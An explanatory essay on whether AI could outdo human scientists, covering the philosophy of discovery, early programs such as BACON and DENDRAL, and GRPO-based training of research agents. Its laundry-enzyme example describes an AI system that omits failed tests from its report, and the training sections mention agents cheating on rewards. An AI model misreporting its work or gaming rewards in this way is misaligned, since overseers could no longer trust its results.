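# Whether AI Will Become Better Than Human Researchers at the Scientific Method, and the Case for Training It on Patterns of Research

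## What does it mean to be better than a human at the scientific method?

The scientific method is the cycle of asking a question, forming hypotheses, testing them, weighing the evidence and revising beliefs. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do parts of this work, including searching the literature, writing and running the code for experiments, analysing data and drafting reports. Some researchers expect them to become better than people at the whole cycle. They argue that research consists largely of steps that recur across projects, and that a model can practise those steps on a computer and get a score within seconds or hours. They add that this kind of practice has already made AI very strong at programming and mathematics. Others reply that the most important research follows no known steps, and that nobody can define a score for it.

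If the optimists are right, AI could do much of science with little human direction, including research on AI itself. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by September 2026 it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to Fortune (2026), some people hope that AI that improves AI would also find ways to keep such systems safe, while many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI capabilities grow beyond human control.

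Nearly all the systems in this debate start from a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text, which lets it answer questions and write code. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model uses the output to write the next command. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) attributes agents' recent usefulness in science partly to scaffolds, so any comparison between "AI" and a scientist evaluates a particular model together with its scaffold.

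In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score (the reward), and training changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A verifier checks each attempt and produces the reward. The verifier can be a suite of tests for a computer program, or proof-checking software for a formal proof. A research plan has no single right answer, so its verifier may be a second language model that marks the plan against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

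### Conduct, results and progress

People who disagree about whether AI will outperform scientists are often comparing different things. One is conduct, meaning how faithfully a researcher follows the norms of inquiry, such as changing one factor at a time, trying to refute a favoured hypothesis, and giving up a belief when the evidence goes against it. Another is results, meaning who finds the better answer to the same question on the same budget. A third is progress, meaning whose work moves a field further over years, counting the questions it opens and the methods other people take up.

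Suppose a company wants a laundry enzyme to work in cold water, and gives an AI system and a team of chemists a month and two hundred laboratory tests each. The system finds a recipe that keeps 80% of the enzyme's activity at ten degrees, while the chemists reach 65%. But the system's records show that it changed several ingredients at once, left failed tests out of its report, and attributed the improvement to calcium without testing the recipe with the calcium removed. The chemists also suspected calcium, ran that test, found they were wrong, and traced the effect to acidity. Five years later, other laboratories have used the finding about acidity on a dozen other enzymes, while the system's recipe still works for only one. The system got the better result, but the chemists did better on conduct and progress. A system could also fail in the opposite way, by running impeccable controlled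 tests on questions nobody needed to ask.

Published comparisons mostly measure results. Google DeepMind describes a case in which Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Peltz picked two candidates based on the literature and decades of experience. Co-Scientist, a DeepMind agent that generates and ranks hypotheses, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Co-Scientist outperformed an expert in this case, but five drugs are a small sample, the account comes from the company that built the agent, and picking candidates is only one step of the scientific method.

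Even when judged only on results, whether AI or humans do better depends on how much time they have. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that on AI research tasks, agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts when time was short and worse when it was long. Roberta Raileanu, who leads a Google DeepMind team on open-ended learning, described the same pattern in a talk covered by Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026): agents improve quickly and then level off, while people keep improving. Models have become much stronger since 2025, so the point at which humans overtake them probably comes later now. But doing better than experts over eight hours doesn't show that an agent would do better over eight months.

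There is also evidence from real cases that the three contests can have different winners. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between results and conduct, as its title indicates. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a finding that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. That does no harm in a contest on one set question, but it could greatly harm a field over a decade.

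The answer also depends on which humans AI is compared with. Ross King, a Cambridge professor who originated the idea of a "Robot Scientist", wants machines that match or surpass the best scientists by 2050, which is a far higher bar than the typical researcher. For progress, the right comparison may be with a scientific community rather than an individual. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Michael Nielsen*, Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, recalls that the physicist Albert Michelson believed to the end of his life in the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, although his own experiments of the 1880s had ruled out some leading theories of it. Physics moved on anyway, because other people held other views. By the same logic, an AI system could apply the scientific method better than any individual scientist and still make a poor scientific community if it runs as ten thousand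 copies that all favour the same ideas.

Finally, somebody has to decide how much human help the AI may have. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes an AI scientific assistant, which supports research under close human direction, from an AI Scientist, which combines hypotheses, experiments, interpretation and revision with a specified degree of autonomy. In practice, this distinction is blurry. Over the six months before OpenAI's report, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If a researcher steers an agent away from a dead end, the researcher deserves part of the credit for good judgement.

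### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting AI to win rests on five claims:

1. Research consists largely of recurring steps.
2. A model can practise these steps in digital tasks that return a result quickly.
3. Reinforcement learning on many such tasks produces skills that transfer, meaning that they also work on tasks of a different kind.
4. Once a machine's speed, memory and parallel copies are added, those skills exceed human ones.
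5. Whatever part of research is left over is not decisive.

If practice works and the skills transfer, AI should conduct research at least as well as a well-trained scientist. Its advantages as a machine are supposed to make its results better than human ones. Whether it also advances scientific fields depends on the claim about the rest of research, beyond answering questions that people pose. Someone who rejects only that claim should still expect AI to beat people at answering those questions, but can remain agnostic about who will move the fields forward.

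Lists of the recurring steps in research are easy to find, but they don't show that a model can learn those steps. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026) gives the traditional list: find patterns in data, propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, analyse the results, and refine the explanation. The review it describes, led by Hector Zenil, argues that AI could one day link these steps into a loop that runs without a scientist. OpenAI sorts its own agents' work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Although these phases include deciding what to work on, high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

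King argues that AI systems already have superhuman scientific powers: they remember vast numbers of facts, reason without logical error and can read every paper. He adds that AI Scientists work faster, longer and more cheaply than people and are easy to multiply. Some of this is too generous to language models, which make logical mistakes and invent facts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* is more careful and credits AI with formally verified deduction only when a proof system is attached. King grants that language models make things up, but thinks this matters less in science, where an invented claim can serve as a hypothesis that an experiment can rule out. That is a fair answer when experiments are quick and cheap, but when each one takes a year, testing many bad hypotheses would waste too much time.

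Shashwat Goel, an AI researcher who blogs as shash42, makes the boldest version of the claims about practice and transfer in *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*. He proposes scientific discovery as the way to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, while most people treat discovery as something superintelligence would be useful for. He argues that text from the internet gave language models the knowledge humanity already has, and that training on discovery would teach them to acquire and create more.

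In his essay, Goel argues that a scientific project needs coherent planning over months, adaptation to new findings, reasoning under uncertainty, learning from few trials, and curiosity about questions nobody has asked. He thinks the models of 2025 lacked all of these. When he discussed research with them, he says, they proposed far too many experiments to test any one hypothesis. He argues that a model rewarded for discovery should acquire the missing abilities, because deep learning at sufficient scale and variety tends to produce whatever abilities its objective requires.

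Many other jobs need the same abilities, so Goel adds three reasons to prefer science for training. Its literature is huge and open. Its claims are verifiable, because experiments show what would have happened otherwise and checking a result usually takes much less work than finding it. Its norms favour truth, whereas training a model to maximise profit or political influence might teach it the same skills along with harmful habits.

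The essay's weakest point is its appeal to verifiability. An experiment can show whether a claim holds up, but not whether it was worth pursuing, and the essay itself says that rewards for impact arrive late and are noisy. Goel also acknowledges that most science cannot run as a digital simulation, that the computing needed would be orders of magnitude beyond what exists, and that he has "little clarity on what the training loop even looks like". The essay is best read as a reason to try, though the method has yet to be found.

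### Practising research instead of imitating papers

Goel argues that language models need more training, even though they have already read a large share of the scientific literature, because papers are a poor way to learn research. A paper gives its main insight in the abstract, so a model needs little ingenuity to predict the rest of the text. Papers also leave out most of the work. A report that a drug slowed tumours in mice at one dose may omit nine doses that did nothing, a contaminated batch and an abandoned first hypothesis. A model trained to continue such reports learns how finished research reads, but gets very few examples of how a person moves from a failed test to a better one.

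The alternative, pattern-based training, rewards a model for carrying out research patterns well over many varied tasks, so that it can use them on new questions. A research pattern is a step or sequence of steps that recurs across projects, such as changing one factor at a time or trying to refute a favoured hypothesis. This approach differs from imitation because the model acts and receives a score for what it did. It also differs from using AI to search for the best answer to one problem. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, generates many candidate algorithms for a given problem, keeps the high scorers and builds new candidates from them. This search produces a better algorithm but doesn't make the models that carry it out any better at research.

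Papers can still supply training material. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract a research goal and a rubric from each of thousands of papers. A second model learned to devise its own research plans for those goals, and was rewarded for satisfying rubrics it could not see. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the untrained model's for 70% of goals. Nobody carried out the plans, so it is unknown whether the experiments would have worked.

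Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, turned to carrying out experiments. They removed a results figure from a paper and gave an agent an hour to reproduce the finding. Papers omit many of the details a replicator needs, and the full experiment often does not fit into an hour, so the agent had to guess what was missing and design a faithful smaller version. Its reward depended on results, such as likeness to the original figure, and on conduct, including whether the experiment tested the paper's claim and whether the agent had cheated. After training on machine-learning papers, the agent beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. The skill therefore carried over to new subject matter, but the task was still to reproduce a known finding in code. The argument would have much stronger support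 if training on replication also made an agent better at choosing and answering new questions.

### What the critics deny

In an essay that followed his interview with Nielsen, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that big conceptual breakthroughs do not fit easily into reinforcement learning, because their worth may become clear only after decades or centuries. His argument leaves room for AI to outperform humans on a great many smaller questions, though he maintains that the rest matter.

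Nielsen's objection is about the recurring steps themselves. He says scientists are clever and know which methods worked before, so they get stuck where those methods fail, and at those points "there's no crank you can turn". This seems right about bottlenecks, almost by definition, but it doesn't show that people get past them in ways machines can't. Nielsen's own remedy is to have many people try different ideas. Parallel copies of a model could do some of that if they differed enough from one another, which is an empirical question.

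The philosopher Alessandra Buccella, in Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, objects that AI models learn only from a world that people have described for them. That fits AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, which depended on decades of human measurements. It fits less well with King's robot laboratories, which run physical experiments and learn from the results. Buccella also objects that science is a social enterprise whose authority rests on human values and shared goals. This objection concerns what deserves to be called science, so someone could accept it and still expect machines to get better results than humans.

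Raileanu is harder to place on either side. She wants to treat discovery as a reinforcement learning problem, and reports early signs that training an agent on more varied research tasks helps it with problems it has never seen. But she thinks nobody yet knows how to reward novelty, taste or a promising dead end.

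## Does research follow steps that can be taught?

The case for AI starts from the claim that research consists largely of recurring steps. Philosophers argued for much of the twentieth century about whether scientific discovery has a method at all. From the 1960s, computer scientists joined the debate by trying to write programs that make discoveries.

### Having an idea and testing it

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream. Chemists accept the structure for other reasons, including that it correctly predicts how many different compounds form when other atoms replace benzene's hydrogens. Philosophers would place the dream in the context of discovery and the predictions in the context of justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, this distinction dominated the philosophy of science for decades.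 Many philosophers concluded that testing an idea follows rules, but that getting one takes a leap of insight that can't be reduced to instructions.

Karl Popper is the best-known defender of the view that there is no logical method of having new ideas, which he set out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He held that logic applies once an idea exists, when the scientist derives predictions from it, compares them with experiments, and rejects the idea if they fail. William Whewell had similarly attributed discoveries in 1840 to "happy thoughts" that no maxim could reliably produce. He denied that anyone could teach an art of discovery, though he added that such thoughts come only to a prepared mind.

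Popper claimed only that no rule of logic leads from data to a new theory. He left it to psychologists to find out how people come up with theories. Comedians have no logical method for writing jokes either, but they still get better with practice. So even if Popper is right that no method guarantees a good theory, a model could still learn to have better ideas, in the sense that more of them survive testing.

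The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that people arrive at hypotheses through a form of reasoning he called abduction. Someone meets a surprising fact, notices that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and concludes that the hypothesis is worth pursuing. For example, if the samples in a laboratory freezer have thawed overnight, a power cut would explain the thaw, so it makes sense to check whether the clock on the microwave is blinking. Scientists reason this way constantly, which makes abduction a good candidate for a recurring step in research.

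But many hypotheses would explain the same thaw, and abduction doesn't provide a way to choose among them. It also doesn't supply the hypothesis, since a researcher has to think of the power cut before noticing that it would explain the thaw. For this reason, the philosopher Mario Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, treats abduction as a logic of pursuit, which helps people decide what to follow up, rather than a logic of discovery.

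### Discovery as search

Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of AI, thought that philosophers had given up too early on finding a logic of discovery. In *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?*, Simon (1973) noted that Popper denies early in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that such a logic exists. Simon argued that scientists solve problems in the same way as people who play chess or do puzzles. They start from a situation and search for a sequence of moves that leads to a goal. There are far too many sequences to try, so they use heuristics, rules of thumb that favour promising moves without guaranteeing a solution.

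Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, distinguished strong methods from weak ones. Strong methods are powerful techniques tailored to a well-understood domain, such as the standard ways of solving an equation. Weak methods need little knowledge and so work almost anywhere. Two examples are generate-and-test, in which one process proposes candidates and another checks them, and means-ends analysis, which finds a difference between the current candidate and the goal, then looks for a change that would reduce it. Nobody has strong methods for an entirely new domain, so discovery there must rely on weak ones.

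DENDRAL, an early program of this kind, was designed to identify a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and colleagues at Stanford began work on it in 1965. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records how heavy the fragments are. DENDRAL generated structures compatible with the molecule's chemical formula, predicted the fragments each would produce, compared the predictions with the measured spectrum, and eliminated the structures that fitted badly. Large molecules have far too many possible structures to test them all, so DENDRAL also used clues in the spectrum to exclude whole families of structures before generating any.

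For example, three ketones share the formula C₅H₁₀O. A ketone has an oxygen atom attached to a carbon inside its chain, and the chain tends to break next to that carbon. In pentan-3-one, the carbon with the oxygen has two carbons on each side, so the break leaves a fragment of mass 57. In the other two ketones, it has one carbon on one side, and their most prominent fragment has mass 43. A spectrum with a strong peak at 57 and almost nothing at 43 therefore rules out the other two.

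DENDRAL did useful work that had previously needed an expert, but it relied on chemists to supply the rules about how molecules break. A successor, Meta-DENDRAL, derived such rules from the spectra of molecules whose structures chemists already knew. In 1976 its developers published some new rules it had found in a chemistry journal. So in the 1970s a program could already use examples to learn some rules that experts had not written down for it.

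Simon's group had a more ambitious target, the famous laws of physics. Their BACON programs applied a few simple heuristics to columns of numbers. If a quantity was the same in every row, the programs proposed that it was a constant. If two quantities rose together, they computed the ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, they computed the product. Each result became a new column, and the programs applied the same heuristics to it.

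Kepler's third law shows how far this can go. It relates a planet's average distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (P). The relation is easiest to see with D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years. *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019) uses modern data, in which Mercury's orbit takes 87.97 days, or 0.241 years.

| | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
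|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.387 | 1 | 5.203 |
| P | 0.241 | 1 | 11.862 |
| D/P | 1.606 | 1 | 0.439 |
| D²/P | 0.621 | 1 | 2.282 |
| D³/P² | 0.998 | 1 | 1.001 |

Distance and period rise together, so BACON computes D/P. This ratio falls as distance rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That quantity rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is almost the same for every planet. These three steps produce Kepler's law without any knowledge of astronomy. Mercury's small shortfall comes from rounding. Jupiter's excess is about the size Newton's theory predicts, because Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, but BACON would treat a deviation that small as noise.

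The version that Simon and colleagues described in 1981, BACON.4, could also change one factor at a time. To find the law that governs gases, it held the amount of gas and the temperature fixed, varied the pressure, and found that pressure times volume stayed constant. It then treated this constant as new data and varied the temperature to find how the constant changed. Finally, it varied the amount of gas. BACON.4 also rediscovered Ohm's law of electric current, the law of refraction and several laws of nineteenth-century chemistry. In these cases, a research pattern was a set of rules that a machine could follow.

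### The trouble with clean data

The obvious objection is that people had done the hard part before BACON started, by choosing distance and period as the variables to examine and leaving out the planets' colours, sizes and moons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this criticism, such a program cannot determine by itself which data are relevant, which to relate, or what form of law to look for.

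Albrecht Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, takes this further by examining the program's input data. The first version, BACON.1, found Kepler's law from three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Its creators acknowledged contriving these figures to fit the law exactly. Heeffer points out that P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 3/5 fits them just as well. This particular point is weaker than he suggests, because a quadratic has three adjustable numbers and can fit any three planets at different distances. A fourth planet would decide between the formulas, since at a distance of 16 Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and Heeffer's formula gives 69.

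His example from optics is more serious. In the second century, Ptolemy tabulated how light bends when it passes from air into water. For rays arriving at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, the table gives angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 in the water, so each increase is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before. That pattern is too neat for raw measurements, and Heeffer thinks it follows an old Babylonian convention for building tables. Good scientists know when to distrust a table, but a program that treated this one as raw data would find a quadratic formula and miss the true law, which involves the sines of the angles. BACON.4 did find the true law, but from a table that already listed the sines.

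Simon and colleagues conceded that neither BACON nor the other program they discussed had discovered anything new to science, and that until such a program did, critics could say the programmers had implicitly given it the answer. They knew of no formal test for that charge. One could only read the program and look for assumptions tailored to the result, and they judged theirs to be reasonably free of them.

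In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) admitted that before anyone can fit a law, they need data that look as if a smooth function could have produced them. He compared this to a rabbit stew recipe that begins with catching a rabbit, but he thought that finding the data was also problem solving. Scientists also search for problems, instruments and ways of representing what they see, and every discovery starts from earlier ones. Kepler, for example, already had the idea that planets go round the Sun.

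Some evidence suggests that the remaining steps have a method too. KEKADA, a later program by Deepak Kulkarni and Simon, simulated how the biochemist Hans Krebs worked out how the body makes urea. When an experiment contradicted its expectations, the program investigated the surprise. Simon (1995), in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, calls this the "surprise heuristic", which is to establish how far the surprising phenomenon extends and then look for its mechanism. He finds the same pattern in Alexander Fleming's response to the mould that was killing his bacteria. The heuristic can be taught only up to a point, because surprise depends on expectations, and forming them takes a great deal of knowledge.

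Douglas Lenat's program AM, the other one in the 1981 paper, came closer to choosing its own questions. It started with about 115 concepts from set theory and hundreds of rules, some of which scored how interesting a concept was. A concept scored well, for example, if it was related to other interesting concepts or if examples of it were neither too easy nor too hard to find. In about an hour of computing, AM arrived at the natural numbers, arithmetic and the primes, and proposed that every even number is the sum of two primes, a famous eighteenth-century conjecture. So Lenat had written down a little research taste as rules. But he later concluded that much of AM's success came from its programming language, in which small changes to a definition often happened to produce meaningful mathematics.

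The objection about data still partly holds. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) reports an experiment in which fourteen people received the planetary data without labels or any hint of where the numbers came from. Four of them found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Simon counted this as evidence that discovery is ordinary problem solving, and for this step it probably is. But Kepler had the necessary observations for seventeen years before he found the law. If four in fourteen people can find it once they have the right two columns of data, most of his achievement must have been something other than finding the formula. Simon's group guessed that scientists spend only 1% to 10% of their time inducing laws from data.

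Today's language models have an advantage over BACON because they were trained on accounts of how a great many scientists chose what to measure, and they can propose variables of their own. We need experiments to find out whether the variables they propose are good.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Alai points out that discovery could have a logic even if every attempt to program it had failed, because that logic might be one that nobody can turn into explicit rules. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, said that "we can know more than we can tell", and thought that much of science was tacit knowledge of this kind.

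Polanyi's book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) uses the example of riding a bicycle. To stay upright, a cyclist steers towards the side on which the bicycle is falling, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help them ride. Another example is a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and some blotches, and suspects the experts of making things up. After a few weeks of looking at new X-rays while the experts discuss them, the student begins to see scars and signs of disease. Polanyi thought people learn research in much the same way, by working alongside someone who is good at it.

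Polanyi's argument works against machines that run only on rules programmers typed in. But the medical student learns from pictures and comments, and a neural network can also learn to recognise diseases from labelled scans without anyone telling it the rules. The argument also supports Goel's doubts about learning research from papers, since an apprentice sees parts of the work that the master would never think to write up.

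Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, held a similar view of how scientists learn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he argued that most research is "normal science", which solves puzzles within a shared framework he called a paradigm. An important part of a paradigm is its exemplars, solved problems on which scientists model their own solutions. A physics student may be able to recite that force equals mass times acceleration but not know how to apply it to a pendulum. Working through many problems teaches the student to see a new situation as similar to a familiar one. Kuhn argued that scientists can share exemplars without agreeing on the rules behind them, or even being able to state any. His account strongly favours training by example for normal science.

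Simon and colleagues found it ironic that Kuhn's normal science looks like the work of experts, who recognise a type of problem and apply a powerful method, while his revolutionary science looks like the work of novices, who try things and backtrack because they don't know what to do next. If they are right, practice on solved problems helps least when a framework fails and science needs a new one. General habits of search might still help, but these are weak methods because they work without much knowledge.

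Paul Feyerabend argued in *Against Method* (1975) that science has no fixed method, because for every rule, however sensible, there are circumstances in which scientists do better to break it. His main example was Galileo, who maintained that the Earth moves despite seemingly good evidence against it. Feyerabend wrote that the only principle that never gets in the way of progress is "anything goes", though he meant this as a joke about people who insist on a universal principle.

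If Feyerabend is right, any list of research patterns will sometimes be wrong to follow, even when it says to abandon a belief because the evidence goes against it. A model rewarded for following the list would learn to follow it in those cases too. Research could still be teachable, since knowing when to break a rule could itself be a skill. But that skill would be hard to learn from the history of science, because historians write much more about the stubborn scientists who turned out to be right than about the many who were wrong.

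### How researchers describe their own work

Working researchers tend to be less worried about whether research has a method, and several in AI have tried to write theirs down. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, developed some of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. Schulman (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, divides the job into choosing problems, making continual progress on them, and developing as a person. Much of his advice on making progress consists of rules that anyone could follow. Keep a daily notebook, and condense it into a summary every week or two. Reimplement published papers, because you know what result to expect and get feedback faster than from original work. If a change brings only a 10% improvement, it had better take about two lines of code, or nobody will use it. (He made up the numbers to illustrate the point.)

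Schulman considers the choice of problems even more important than technical skill, but he offers fewer rules for it. He thinks taste develops over years, as people see which ideas later work builds on and which are forgotten. Reading critically and working near experienced people can speed this up. He also finds it hard to tell when someone has tried an idea for long enough, because one wrong detail can make a good idea look like a bad one. As a rule of thumb, he suggests looking back over several months. Researchers who spent a large share of that time on projects they left half-finished for something newer should probably switch less.

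In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei, an AI researcher who has worked at Google and OpenAI, compares research to sports and music, which people learn through practice. He names four skills: choosing an idea, designing and running experiments, writing the paper, and maximising its impact. He calls experimental design "typically straightforward", and checks for rigour by asking colleagues what he has missed. Research taste, for Wei, is the skill of choosing ideas. He gives some criteria for it, such as preferring simple and general topics, but credits much of his own development to working closely with a very successful researcher who had no interest in incremental ideas. He also admits that aiming for as many conference acceptances as possible early in his career led to some incremental work, an example of how human researchers, too, learn the wrong thing from a bad reward.

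Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, has supervised more than twenty papers. He divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it until it is familiar, testing hypotheses, and distilling the results into something others can use. He gives plenty of concrete advice for each stage, but thinks people learn to judge what to do next, and when to change direction, mainly by making predictions and finding out whether they were right. A mentor speeds this up by supplying the right answers sooner, which Nanda compares to giving a learner "supervised data", the machine-learning term for examples paired with correct answers.

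All three can state rules for running and recording experiments, but they say that choosing what to work on comes mostly with experience. Experts can rate an idea without being able to state the rule behind their rating, even after thinking hard about it. Mario Krenn's research group in Germany asked more than a hundred research group leaders to rate how interesting they found AI-generated ideas, and collected over four thousand ratings. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

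These accounts are limited evidence for the premise. They come from successful people in a field where many experiments finish within hours or days, and Nanda only hopes that his advice applies beyond sciences with fast feedback. Simon based his theory on first-rank scientists, and wrote that unproductive ones may work quite differently, but "they haven't been much studied". If unproductive scientists also keep notebooks and change one factor at a time, those steps don't explain why others succeed.

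Still, the steps of research don't have to be written as rules to be teachable. Linguists have never written down a complete grammar of English, yet language models produce grammatical English because they have seen an enormous number of examples. To learn research patterns the same way, a model would need many examples of people or machines carrying them out, or many attempts of its own, along with some feedback about which ones went well. That is plausible for designing a control experiment or tracking down a bug, where the feedback can arrive the same day. It is much harder for choosing problems, because a researcher may see the results of only a few dozen of their own choices in a career.

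## How can reinforcement learning train a model to do research?

Reinforcement learning needs a way to turn the scores of a model's attempts into changes in the model. A popular method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train a model on mathematics. It works the same way for an algebra problem and a day of experiments, as long as each attempt gets a score.

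### Learning from a group of attempts

Suppose the task is to find out why an image classifier fails on photographs taken at night. The model attempts the task four times, and the attempts differ because it chooses its words partly at random. In one attempt, it varies brightness and colour separately and finds that brightness causes the failures. The verifier scores this attempt 0.9. In two others, it confirms that night photographs cause the failures but doesn't establish why, and each scores 0.5. In the last, it retrains the classifier without investigating anything, and the attempt scores 0.1.

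GRPO then compares each score with the rest of the group. The result is called the attempt's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, μ is the group's mean reward, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The mean of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.5. To get the standard deviation, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) averages the squared distances from the mean and takes the square root. The squared distances are 0.16, 0, 0 and 0.16, which average 0.08, so σ is about 0.283. The advantages are therefore about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

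A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The last step adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the tokens in the 0.9 attempt become slightly more likely and those in the 0.1 attempt slightly less likely. GRPO limits how much one round can change these probabilities, and usually also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original version. The model then attempts other tasks, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of rounds.

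GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need to be given the task's difficulty. A score of 0.5 is good if the other attempts got 0.2, and bad if they got 0.8. Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate what score to expect.

This comparison also has drawbacks. If all four attempts get the same score, none is above average and the model learns nothing, so the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate tiny differences, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as the scores above, even if the differences are only noise in the verifier. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr. Kernel* that including an attempt's own score in the average is another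 flaw, so they compare each attempt with the average of the others instead.

GRPO can only reinforce what the model already does sometimes. If none of the four attempts had varied brightness separately, there would have been no good attempt to reinforce.

### What makes a task easy to train on

The choice of verifier largely determines what a model can learn. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, notes that many tasks take far less effort to check than to solve. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions:

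1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The score closely tracks how good the solution really is.
5. The score can rank solutions, rather than only passing or failing them.

Writing a faster sorting program meets all of these conditions, but testing a new diet does not. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose and years to test.

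"Law" is a strong word for this. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. But he also says a benchmark that fails those conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with. The mechanism is still plausible, because GRPO learns from differences between scores. Slow scoring gives it fewer differences to learn from, and noisy scoring makes more of them misleading.

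Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing something beforehand, such as an answer key. Researchers have used this method to apply GRPO to research. They can take a question that a published paper has already answered, or generate data from a rule and hide the rule from the model. Either way, scoring is quick and fairly reliable, but the model only practises on questions whose answers somebody already knows.

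### Rewarding results and rewarding conduct

An outcome reward scores only the final result of an attempt, such as the accuracy of the repaired classifier, while a process reward scores the steps that led to it.

Outcome rewards teach bad habits when a poor method happens to produce a good result. The AI system in the laundry enzyme example found the better recipe, but it changed several ingredients at once and wrongly concluded that calcium caused the improvement. An outcome reward would have reinforced both mistakes along with the success.

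Outcome rewards also give little information about which steps of a long project helped. In the night photography example, GRPO gives the same advantage of +1.41 to every token in the best attempt, including any spent on a pointless literature search. Over enough attempts this averages out, because pointless searches also appear in attempts that score badly. But longer projects have more steps to sort into useful and useless, and each attempt takes more compute.

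One remedy is partial credit. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained models for competitions in which each entrant gets some data and tries to build the most accurate predictor. An agent earned 0.3 for a valid entry, plus 0.1 for beating the median competitor, 0.2 for reaching bronze, 0.2 for silver, 0.1 for gold, and 0.1 for laying out its reasoning in the required format. An entry that just reached bronze could score 0.7. This gives a weak model something to work towards, but almost all the credit still depends on the final entry, and a model can win gold without understanding why its method works.

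Scoring the steps directly requires a judge that can recognise good ones. A judge that rewards rigorous-sounding language will train a model to overuse phrases like "as a control". A model rewarded only for its steps might also run careful experiments that never answer the question. Training a model to do research therefore requires rewarding both the steps and the result. A measured result is hard to fake with writing style, and a judge that reads the code can detect when a good result came from a trick.

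### Training a model to replicate papers

The replication training by Falck and colleagues rewarded both. An agent has an hour to reproduce a figure removed from a paper, with internet access and a seventh of a powerful graphics processor. The tasks, called Replica, come from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. The 242 training tasks are from machine learning, and the 68 test tasks are from AI work in other sciences.

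The agent, Faraday, is a model with 27 billion weights that directs a much larger one. It plans experiments, hands the programming to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and checks the results. In the final stages Codex ran on GPT-5.5, which by one estimate has about 5 trillion weights. Only the small model was trained, so the training concentrated on deciding what to test, shrinking experiments to fit the hour, and judging whether to trust the results.

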